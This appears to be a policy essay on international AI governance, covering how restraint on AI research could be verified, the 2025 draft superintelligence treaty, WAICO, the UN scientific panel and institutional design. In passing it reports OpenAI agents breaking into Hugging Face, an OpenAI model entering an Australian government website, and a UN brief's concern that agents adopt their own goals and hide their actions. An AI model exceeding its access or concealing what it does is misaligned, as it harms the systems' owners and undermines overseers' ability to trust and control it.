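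In *Prioritizing International AI Research, Not Regulation*, Frazier (2024) doubts that the CERN model would work for AI. CERN came out of unusual historical conditions and particle physics has unusual needs, while AI researchers are spread across many places. He prefers a body like the IPCC and thinks international research should concentrate on risks, which companies have little commercial reason to study. Such a body might not need a large staff. At the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety in the United States, fewer than ten engineers and scientists design and run the crash tests, and regulators and carmakers take note of the results.

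A joint laboratory that studied only safety could admit Chinese and American researchers without building a new frontier model. It would not stop anyone from racing, and some of its methods would make models more useful as well as safer. But it would avoid the two worst outcomes of a larger project, which are creating a new competitor and forming a rival alliance that frightens the other side. It could start with work the institutes already know how to do, such as repeating a test of a model's hacking ability in Beijing and London until the scores match.

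## Checking that restraint is being kept

If rivals promised not to pursue or publish some kind of research, each would want to know whether the others were keeping the promise. Even if two institutes repeat a test of a finished model until their scores match, the test cannot show that a laboratory has stopped working on its next model.

### Why research is harder to check than missiles

Algorithmic research is harder to detect than missile silos, which satellites can photograph, or the production of advanced AI chips, which only a few factories make. Testing a new algorithmic idea takes computers, but often not many. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the new methods behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 came from experiments on the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Scher knows of no reliable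 way to find every cluster that small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so anyone who wants to advance the frontier eventually needs more chips and becomes easier to notice.

Anyone can see a paper that breaks a promise not to publish. But if no paper appears, the laboratory may have dropped the work or may be continuing it in secret. Missing fission papers alerted Georgy Flerov to secret research, but AI companies so often leave work unpublished that a missing paper would not alert anyone.

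It is also hard to write a rule that new research won't make obsolete. Lamberth and Scharre note in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* that before the First World War governments banned only poison gas fired in projectiles, but Germany released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. A ban that described today's training methods could fail in the same way.

### What an inspection gives away

Governments rarely let inspectors look at everything, though doing so would remove most doubts. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Inspection has to reveal enough to show that a state is not cheating, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the deal. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions, so no agreement is possible even if both sides would be better off with one.

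Cheating is harder to deter when a government has more to gain from it. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) applies to AI the standard rule that a government is deterred only if its chance of being caught exceeds gain/(gain + penalty). The chance must exceed 50% if the gain from cheating equals the penalty, and 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. A government that expects superintelligence to decide the balance of power would therefore need very close watching.

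By 1996, Iraq had suspended the weapons programmes banned after the 1991 Gulf War, but it still obstructed inspectors because it feared that the United States would use their findings to overthrow Saddam Hussein. American intelligence agencies knew that Iraq was good at hiding things, so the lack of evidence of banned weapons did not reassure them, and the United States invaded in 2003. Agreements have worked better when they did not need inspectors. Between the world wars, the most successful naval limits covered only the largest warships, whose construction spies could follow.

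Restraint in AI research is hard to check because the evidence is what laboratories want to keep secret. An inspector can count missiles without learning how to build one, but to confirm that a laboratory isn't improving its training methods, an inspector would have to read its code, which contains the methods it already has. Scher suggests that an AI system could read the code and report only violations. Both sides would then have to trust that system and believe that the laboratory had shown it everything.

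### The draft agreement of November 2025

The fullest current proposal is a draft treaty that Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and want to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, because they think it could cause human extinction. Their draft goes much further than a publication norm. It restricts four kinds of research:

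- better ways to train general-purpose AI, if they would significantly raise its capabilities or sharply cut the computing power it needs;
- ways to train AI across scattered sites that nobody monitors;
- advances in manufacturing AI chips;
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

Research on a particular use, such as medical diagnosis, remains free as long as it does not advance general abilities.

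A Research Controls division, with a representative from each member country, would decide which restricted research governments must monitor and which they must stop. Members could not fund, teach or publish prohibited research. The division would be part of a technical body under an Executive Council. The council's first two members, the United States and China, would each have a veto. If delay seemed dangerous, the technical body's director could change the boundaries alone for 30 days.

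The draft would also ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek-R1 took. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and could use only techniques on an approved list. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s would take about a week to reach the lower limit and two years to reach the upper one.

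American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics or now worked on something similar, keep track of where those researchers worked, and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. A central office would collect members' reports and pass everything unfiltered to the United States and China. If there were credible evidence against a site, its government would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. As a last resort, members could use cyberattacks or military force to destroy AI hardware.

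A large gap in this plan is that the United States or China could block an inspection on its own territory, because each of these inspections needs the Council's consensus. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence, which the draft encourages. Because the remedies include military force, a mistaken conclusion could be very dangerous.

### Objections and the replies to them

**Scientific freedom.** Scher and colleagues agree that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they argue that limits on chips would not last without it, because better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability to about a third each year. After five years, a model that once took 10²⁴ operations would take about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level anyone would be monitoring. This is a good argument that a long halt would need limits on research, but it does not show that officials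 could choose well which research to restrict. Many safety methods also make models more useful, so a ban on better training methods could stop some of the safety work that a halt is supposed to allow time for.

Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to keep track of many of them. They expect intelligence agencies to notice large secret projects but admit that a small one might need only a few people and ordinary computers. In his later paper, Scher guesses that making the research a crime would cut it to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, though he calls this figure speculative. Scher and colleagues also accept that governments do not yet want such a treaty, so they propose starting with transparency measures.

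A government could use lists of researchers and monitoring of their work to persecute people it dislikes. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence could put far more power in the hands of one to ten people, and that shared control, narrow powers and openness would limit abuse. Their comparison will persuade people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who doubt it would have to accept new surveillance powers to prevent something that may not happen. Scher himself warns that careless use of such measures could lead to political repression and suppress legitimate research.

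The draft is also becoming outdated. In August 2025, its authors thought that existing models could not obviously speed up research much. Since then, models have made discoveries largely on their own, such as the weakness that Claude Mythos Preview found in HAWK. So inspectors would now also have to check what people ask existing models to do, which the authors consider more invasive than checking for new training.

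### What computers can reveal

Records of computing use are good evidence about data centres that inspectors already know about. Belfield proposes giving auditors anonymised usage reports, which inspectors could compare with what they find on site. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose adding security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure power use. They expect that cheats could get around these devices until engineers have done much more work on them. Cryptographic proofs are still too slow for routine checks.

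Hidden computers are a harder problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can usually spot a site with 10,000 H100s, because it needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. But a hundred H100s fit in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. A state that is actively hiding its chips might conceal even a site with 10,000 to 100,000 of them. About a million of the world's 20 million frontier AI chips may have no traceable owner.

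Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts continuously, as much as 20 American homes. BC Hydro, a Canadian power company, used its meters to look for cannabis growers who were stealing electricity, and cut the thefts by more than 80%. Parshall estimates that each of those sites used 20 to 40 kilowatts.

A cheat could hide the chips by running them on a larger business's electricity supply. About 235,000 American sites are big enough to conceal 16 H100 chips each. A secret training run of 10²⁶ operations would need about 130 such sites. Inspectors visiting fewer than 3,000 sites a year at random would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 130 within two years. American workplace-safety inspectors already make about 30,000 visits a year.

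Inspectors would find research much harder to detect than training, because a team testing ideas may need only one site. Finding that site with the same certainty would take about 112,000 inspections a year, since inspectors would have to visit 95% of the candidates. Parshall also assumes that the inspectors can trust the electricity data. An American agency looking for a private cheat could trust it, but a Chinese agency that suspected the American government could not.

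Inspectors might have more success looking for the results of secret research. Scher proposes reviewing the code of every large training run in a monitored data centre for undeclared methods. A team that made a discovery in secret would then risk exposure by using it on the biggest computers.

### Papers, spies and interviews

The International Atomic Energy Agency already searches scientific literature for signs of undeclared nuclear work. An AI body could similarly look for specialists who suddenly stop publishing, or for models that improve faster than their declared training would explain. Neither sign would be proof. A specialist may have stopped because they joined a company that forbids publication, and outsiders cannot test a model that is kept secret.

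Intelligence agencies can look for hiring, chip rentals and private messages that reveal a secret project. But a government that makes its findings public may expose its source, and if it keeps the source hidden, others have little reason to believe it.

Interviews need no new technology, and chemical weapons inspectors already have the right to question staff. The draft allows a researcher's own government to oversee the conversation, which would protect the researcher from bullying or recruitment by foreign officials. This oversight would also make the researcher much less likely to answer honestly if that government had ordered the research. Lie detectors would not solve this, since scientists have not shown them to be reliable for screening.

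### How likely someone is to talk

Whistleblowers may be the best hope of discovering a small secret project. Scher and Thiergart (2025) judge in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that governments could have spies, whistleblower schemes and interviews working within a year. Baker and colleagues agree that whistleblower schemes are ready to use but think it is unclear how well they would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

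Suppose that a secret programme has 50 insiders and each independently has a 2% chance of reporting it each year. The chance that nobody reports it in a given year is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one person does is about 64%. By the rule above, that risk would deter a government only if its loss from punishment would be more than about 57% of its gain from success.

The insiders' decisions to report are probably not independent, because they all work for the same government, which chooses them for loyalty and can threaten all their families at once. One arrest could silence all of them. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the government has permanently frightened all 50 into silence, and that otherwise each has a 4% chance of reporting each year. Each insider's average chance of reporting is still 2% a year.

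| Secret programme | Chance of a report within one year | Chance of a report within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 insiders who decide independently | 64% | 95% |
| 50 insiders who may all be too frightened | 44% | 50% |
| 10 insiders who decide independently | 18% | 45% |

Years without a report are weak evidence that nothing is happening if everyone who knows may have been too afraid to speak. Automation also reduces the number of people who could report, because a programme that needs 50 researchers today might need only 10 once AI does most of the research.

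The draft tries to make each person more likely to report violations by banning retaliation, cancelling confidentiality agreements that forbid such reports, and offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Asylum matters most, since a government that runs a secret programme is unlikely to keep its other promises. Paying whistleblowers could also help. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives people who report financial crime between 10% and 30% of the penalties it collects, and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But Scher and colleagues worry that governments would see such rewards as paying their citizens to betray them.

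### The Soviet biological weapons programme

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and producing such weapons but provides for no inspections. Soviet leaders then expanded their programme. From 1973 they built up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that eventually employed about 30,000 people. It did some real work on vaccines and medicines, so most of what outsiders could see had an innocent explanation.

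In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. A country that suspected a violation could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The United States and China would have a similar veto over inspections under the 2025 draft.

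No Biopreparat scientist told the West about it until October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of its institutes, defected to Britain. Many employees did not know what their work was for. But even if only 1,000 did, and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, there would have been about 20 reports a year. Fear, privilege and secrecy kept the real rate far lower. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who defected in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had also assumed the Americans were cheating, which made their own work easier to justify.

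American and British experts visited four of the sites in January 1991. Their hosts denied everything, but the visitors left convinced that the programme was real. President Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992, twenty years after the treaty. A secret AI programme could be harder to detect, because it could be much smaller than Biopreparat and would not need to store biological agents such as anthrax.

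### What rivals can check, and what they can agree without checking

| Promise | What rivals can check now | What new technology could add |
|---|---|---|
| Not to publish a method | Any public breach | Very little |
| Not to train large models in secret | Most large sites that nobody has tried to hide | Better detection of small or hidden sites |
| Not to use banned methods in known data centres | Records, staff interviews and auditors' reports | Automatic checks that keep the code private |
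| Not to do small secret experiments | Only what informers and spies reveal | No reliable method is in sight |

An unverified agreement can still be worth having if neither side would lose much from the other's cheating. The United States had given up biological weapons on its own in 1969, so it would have kept to the Biological Weapons Convention even if the Soviet Union did not. A laboratory that agrees not to publish instructions for making a pathogen gives up almost nothing if a rival breaks the agreement, and the breach would be public. The same is true of agreements to warn each other of accidents or to report software flaws to the people who can fix them.

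An unverified promise to stop capability research for years is much riskier. The side that kept it might discover too late that it had lost the race, and fear of this would give both sides a reason to cheat. Short pauses would be safer. Lamberth and Scharre find that states keep agreements mainly because they expect rivals to respond to a violation in kind, and that it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding. Two governments could therefore agree to a 30-day pause in large training runs and renew it only while both were satisfied. A government that cheated would gain about a month before each renewal, and the other could resume work as soon as it became suspicious.

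## Choosing the form and membership of the body

The right institution depends on the job. Two governments can renew a 30-day pause with a phone call, but delaying the publication of dangerous papers in twenty countries takes a permanent staff, a budget and rules about who decides. Microsoft's *Global Governance* (2024), a collection of case studies on aviation, nuclear power, climate science and finance, likewise concludes that asking which governance functions AI needs is more useful than asking which existing institution to copy.

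### What each kind of body can do about racing

Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, in *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), listed eight functions and grouped them into four possible bodies.

| Proposed body | Main job | Precedents | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Agree on the evidence about risks and benefits | The climate panel, IPCC | Political pressure, and too little research to review |
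| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set standards, help countries meet them and perhaps monitor them | The aviation and nuclear agencies | Persuading states to join, and keeping up with the technology |
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Give more countries access to advanced AI | Gavi, which buys vaccines for poorer countries | Spreading dangerous abilities along with useful ones |
| AI Safety Project | Do safety research on a large scale | CERN and ITER | Getting access to models, and drawing researchers away from companies |

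Ho and colleagues also judged which functions would reduce the dangers of competition between states. They gave a clear yes only to monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips, a maybe to developing frontier AI together and widening access to it, and a no to safety research, scientific consensus and standards. On this view, the bodies that are easiest to create would not directly restrain a race.

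The "no" for scientific consensus seems too strict. In Roussel's and Abraham's models, whether states race depends partly on how bad they think a catastrophe would be, and a scientific panel can change that belief in several governments at once. But the panel cannot tell a government what its rival is doing, so a government that already fears a catastrophe may keep racing.

A standards and inspection agency could supply that missing information. A club of allies could agree on rules faster because its members already trust one another, and it could stop their companies from undercutting each other on safety. But it would leave out the rival its members fear most. An arrangement between the United States and China would include that rival, but neither government could turn to a neutral third party when they disagreed about a test or an incident.

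### Copying the nuclear agency

President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953, and it opened in 1957 with both the United States and the Soviet Union as members. Its 35-member board reserves seats for the countries most advanced in nuclear technology, but no country has a veto. The agency's powers grew slowly. Most countries accepted inspection of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. After inspectors found in 1991 that Iraq had hidden a weapons programme, the agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites.

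Belfield proposes a similar International AI Agency, which would promote research and share benefits as well as monitor safety rules. It would develop in five steps: joint tests of frontier models, a stronger network of safety institutes, safeguards agreed at the AI summits, monitoring, and trial inspections of data centres. The institutes have begun the joint tests. Agreement on safeguards looks less likely than it did in 2024, because political support for safety at the summits has weakened.

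To persuade countries to join, Belfield would let them import the most advanced AI chips only if the agency had certified their rules. Chips are a good point of control because, he notes, many steps in making them depend on one to three companies, whereas each product on the main nuclear export-control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

This could work well on a country that needs foreign chips and has no hope of leading the race. It would have much less effect on the two leaders. The United States already controls much of the supply, and China is developing its own chips because it cannot rely on American permission. The United States could offer to lift its export controls if China joined, but it would then give up one of its main advantages.

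The IAEA is a misleading model in one important respect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not require the five nuclear powers it recognises to accept inspections, although they have volunteered some civilian sites. An AI agency built the same way would inspect laboratories in Brazil and Indonesia but not those in the United States and China. It could keep new competitors out of the race, but slowing the leaders would require inspections that the IAEA has never been able to demand of the nuclear powers.

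### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai, where WAICO will have its headquarters. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that aims to make AI "beneficial, safe and fair". A Council of members makes decisions and can admit observers, and a Secretariat carries out the decisions, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026).

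The founders of the World AI Cooperation Organization include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries (Stan, 2026, *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*). Eight more countries signed the founding agreement at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (CCTV News, 2026, *又有多国签署《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》*). By November China counted 38 founding members.

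The United States did not sign, and reports of the signings do not name Britain, Japan or any member of the European Union. Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that officials from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that opened in Shanghai the next day, so these countries had a chance to hear about the plan.

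WAICO has a research role, but mostly as development aid. *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (Sun and Zhou, 2026) lists three tasks for it. The first is to help developing countries build AI skills through training, technical cooperation and joint research. The second is to match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and to encourage shared open-source projects. The third is to support the United Nations and a fair system of global governance. The RCC, a regional communications body whose members include Russia and Kazakhstan, adds common technical standards to the list in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

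None of these accounts mentions rules on publication, warnings of incidents or inspections. Sun and Zhou report that membership will not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. WAICO therefore does not yet restrain racing, and the support for open source could spread capabilities faster. WAICO might ease the race a little if countries that expect access to good AI feel less need to build their own frontier models. Around the launch, Xi made offers of this kind, promising 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026).

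Progress since July has been mostly on the legal side. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November (Beijing Daily's *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026)). China was the first member to ratify, and its foreign ministry said three days later that it was still working to get the organisation running (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). It is too early to tell whether the Council will take on safety work. It could start with a common form for incident reports, which would not restrict anyone's research.

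### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve as individuals and assess published research without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where all 193 member states can discuss the panel's findings and compare their policies. Neither can make binding rules, and both deal only with non-military AI.

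The panel released a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, just before the first Dialogue. It covered seven areas, from the economy to child safety, and found that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late for governments to act (Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026)). Governments, companies, academics and civil-society groups then met in Geneva for two days, according to Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026).

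The first brief on a single subject from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI is a better test of the panel's usefulness. *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), published on 21 September, examines how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It says the immediate lesson is that basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked. The panel's more serious concern is that current training can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and hide what they do. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of collective security.

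Two months is fast for a UN body but far too slow for a warning. Chinese officials should find the brief's account of an American accident easier to believe because it does not come from Washington or OpenAI. But the brief is not a fully independent check on the International AI Safety Report, because Yoshua Bengio leads that report and co-chairs the panel with the journalist Maria Ressa.

The United States has opposed the project. In September 2025 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert central control over AI. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China voted in favour, and it presents WAICO as a way of supporting the UN. The panel cannot inspect anyone, so China gave up little by supporting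 it, and the vote does not show that China would accept a stronger body.

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, argues in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that such panels need both political support from governments and freedom from their influence. The American vote weakens that support. It also means the panel could lose some of its standing in Washington simply because Beijing approves of it.

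### Starting with two countries or with everyone

The United States and China have most of the leading developers, so a rule that both accepted would cover most frontier research. Two governments can also settle details faster than the 193 members of the United Nations, and keep secrets better. But their laws do not apply to a laboratory in Paris or a student in São Paulo who publishes research that the two governments have agreed to withhold. Other countries also bear the consequences of accidents, as Australia did when an OpenAI model got into a government website.

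UN Secretary-General António Guterres said at WAICO's launch that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). *人工智能全球治理重在行动* (2026), a commentary in the Chinese state newspaper Economic Daily, complains that developing countries are badly under-represented. The complaint is fair, though it also suits China, which gains influence by leading those countries. A country that had no part in writing a rule on publication may reasonably suspect that the leading countries wrote it to stay ahead.

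Ho and colleagues say that a small club of similar countries can decide quickly, but may find it harder to enlist others later. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, shows that a club can grow. The G7 created it in 1989, Russia joined in 2003 and China in 2007, and more than 200 countries and territories have now promised to follow its standards. Ho and colleagues point out that many non-members adopt the standards because they think doing so serves their own interests. Countries also fear being put on the task force's list of weak performers, which can make it harder for them to deal with foreign banks.

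A club for AI could reduce resentment among outsiders by publishing its entry conditions at the start and giving them something useful before they join, such as warnings about flaws in software they use. It would have to invite China early, because China would have a good reason to refuse rules that were already finished.

### Rival blocs

Two blocs are already starting to form. The testing network of safety institutes includes the United States but not China, and China leads WAICO, which the United States has not joined. If each bloc developed its own tests and shared warnings only with its members, a flaw that one bloc had found could go unfixed in the other. Each bloc might also treat the success of its own institution as part of the race. A developing country would have to choose whose standards to adopt, perhaps in return for chips or training.

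Competition between blocs could still help poorer countries by giving them two offers to compare. Sun and Zhou report that WAICO members remain free to cooperate with others, so joining does not force a country to choose. A country in both groups could pass test methods and safety notices between them, unless either side had marked them confidential. The two groups could also agree to accept the same incident report form and repeat each other's tests, which would require much less trust than a merger.

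### Companies, rules and the number of bodies

Companies hold the models and usually learn about incidents first, so a body that excluded them would depend on governments to ask the right questions. But companies with votes could weaken the rules or write them to burden smaller competitors. Much of the literature on institutions comes from the industry. Several employees of Google DeepMind or OpenAI co-wrote the Ho paper, and Microsoft's scheme starts with industry standards, with national laws and international agreements building on them. A reasonable compromise is to require companies to report, let them comment on draft rules, and leave the votes to governments.

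A binding treaty makes it harder for a new president or chief executive to drop a promise, but it is slow to make, even when it demands little. Almost four months after the WAICO signing, China was the only member to have ratified, and an American treaty needs the consent of two thirds of the Senate. Voluntary rules can start within weeks and change as the technology does, but a company can abandon them when they become burdensome. Since Lamberth and Scharre found that legal form matters less than the expected response to cheating, a body could begin with voluntary rules and publish who follows them. Duties that depend on inspectors entering a data centre would still need to be legally binding.

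A single organisation would be easier for small countries to follow, and its inspectors could use what its researchers learned. But giving it the power to punish companies would make it harder for its scientists to gain their confidence, and a dispute over inspections could also shut down the channel for warnings. Microsoft expects AI to be governed by a "regime complex", meaning many overlapping formal and informal organisations, as most international problems now are. Separate bodies seem the better choice as long as they share definitions. Otherwise, one body might classify an event as an incident while another does not.

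### Money and access to reports

If members paid on the UN's current scale, the United States would provide 22% of the budget and China about 20%, together about $42 million a year for a body costing $100 million. Depending on one large payer is risky. The United States, long the World Health Organization's largest government funder, left the organization in January 2026. A host country may pay more to start a body quickly, but other countries will then suspect that the host controls it.

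Companies could contribute through a levy. A charge of 0.01% on the $650 billion that the big American technology companies announced they would spend on AI in a single year would raise $65 million. Governments should set the levy by law and collect it themselves, so that no company could threaten to stop paying after an unwelcome finding.

Access to sensitive reports is harder to arrange. Members pay for the body and want to read its reports, but each extra reader makes a leak more likely. If each member government had an independent 1% chance of leaking sensitive reports in a given year, the chance of at least one leak would be 2% with two members, 32% with 38 and 86% with 193.

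A large body can function only if most members do not see most secrets. Every member could receive the facts it needs to protect itself, such as which software to repair. If a company reported an attack, a small technical staff drawn from several countries would see how it worked, but the company would keep its design secrets. Members would have to trust the staff not to favour anyone, so each should be able to ask an independent reviewer whether it was left out of a warning that affected it.

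### Comparing three candidates

The table compares three bodies that governments could plausibly build in the next few years: a joint US-China office developed from the two countries' incident channel, the existing testing network with China added, and an agency open to every state.

| Job | US-China office | Testing network plus China | Worldwide agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings | Good: few people need to act, and they can reach leaders | Fair: experts understand the problem but cannot speak for their governments | Fair: it reaches every affected country, but leaks are likely |
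| Joint tests | Fair: both sides have the skills, but nobody neutral can settle disputes | Good: it has run three exercises, and third countries can repeat a disputed test | Weak: most members lack the staff and computers |
| Publication rules | Fair: it covers most frontier laboratories but not other countries' researchers | Weak: its members measure models and do not control publishing | Fair: its rules would reach furthest but take longest to agree |
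| Shared research | Weak: suspicion would limit it to a few safe topics | Good for test methods, weak for anything close to training secrets | Good for training and open science, weak for sensitive work |
| Compliance checks | Fair: each side has a strong reason to watch the other, but can refuse entry | Weak: it has no right to inspect | Fair at best: it could treat everyone alike, but only if the leaders let inspectors in |

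These ratings assume that governments give each body a competent staff and do not sabotage it. They are judgements about what each form makes easier, since none of the three yet exists as described. None of the three does well at setting publication rules or checking compliance, the two jobs that would restrain research most directly. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI safety, mapped international efforts in *Global Governance of AI* and found no initiative on compliance or emergency response. The US-China channel has since begun to fill the gap in emergency response.

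The network's weakness on publication would be the easiest to repair. Its members could recommend how much detail to release about dangerous test results, and their governments could make following that advice a condition of research grants. The condition would not bind companies that fund their own research. Changes in staffing or procedure would not help with inspections if the United States or China refused to admit inspectors.

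### How an outsider could tell that it works

Bodies of this kind tend to count meetings, members and declarations, which show activity but not restraint. The following signs would be more useful, provided the body published them as yearly totals without naming anyone.

| Sign | What would count as success | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | Members reported most of the incidents that later became public | A larger total may only mean more accidents |
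| Time to notify | The typical delay falls from days to hours | Members may send quick notices with nothing in them |
| Early warnings | Affected countries hear before they find the problem themselves | Members may report only what others would soon discover |
| Releases changed | Developers delay or alter a model after a shared finding | They may have planned the change anyway |
| Repeated tests | Institutes in rival countries reach the same result | The tests may be too easy |

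The first sign needs to be compared with public events. Suppose members report 4 incidents in the first year and 14 in the second. If 10 serious incidents came to light in the first year and 20 in the second, including all those reported, the share that members reported rose from 40% to 70%. If 35 came to light in the second year instead, the share stayed at 40%, and members became no more open even though they reported more incidents.

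The best evidence that shared information affects decisions is that developers change their releases after receiving it. The body could ask each developer to deposit its release plan before a joint test and afterwards publish how the actual release differed, with commercial details removed. A developer might then write a reckless plan so that changing it would look responsible, so reviewers would need to compare the plan with the developer's earlier practice.

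An outsider could measure the race itself, which none of these signs does, by tracking how long companies allow for outside testing before release. Brundage found that this period had shrunk. If rivals became less afraid of one another, it should grow and stay long even when a competitor is about to release something better.
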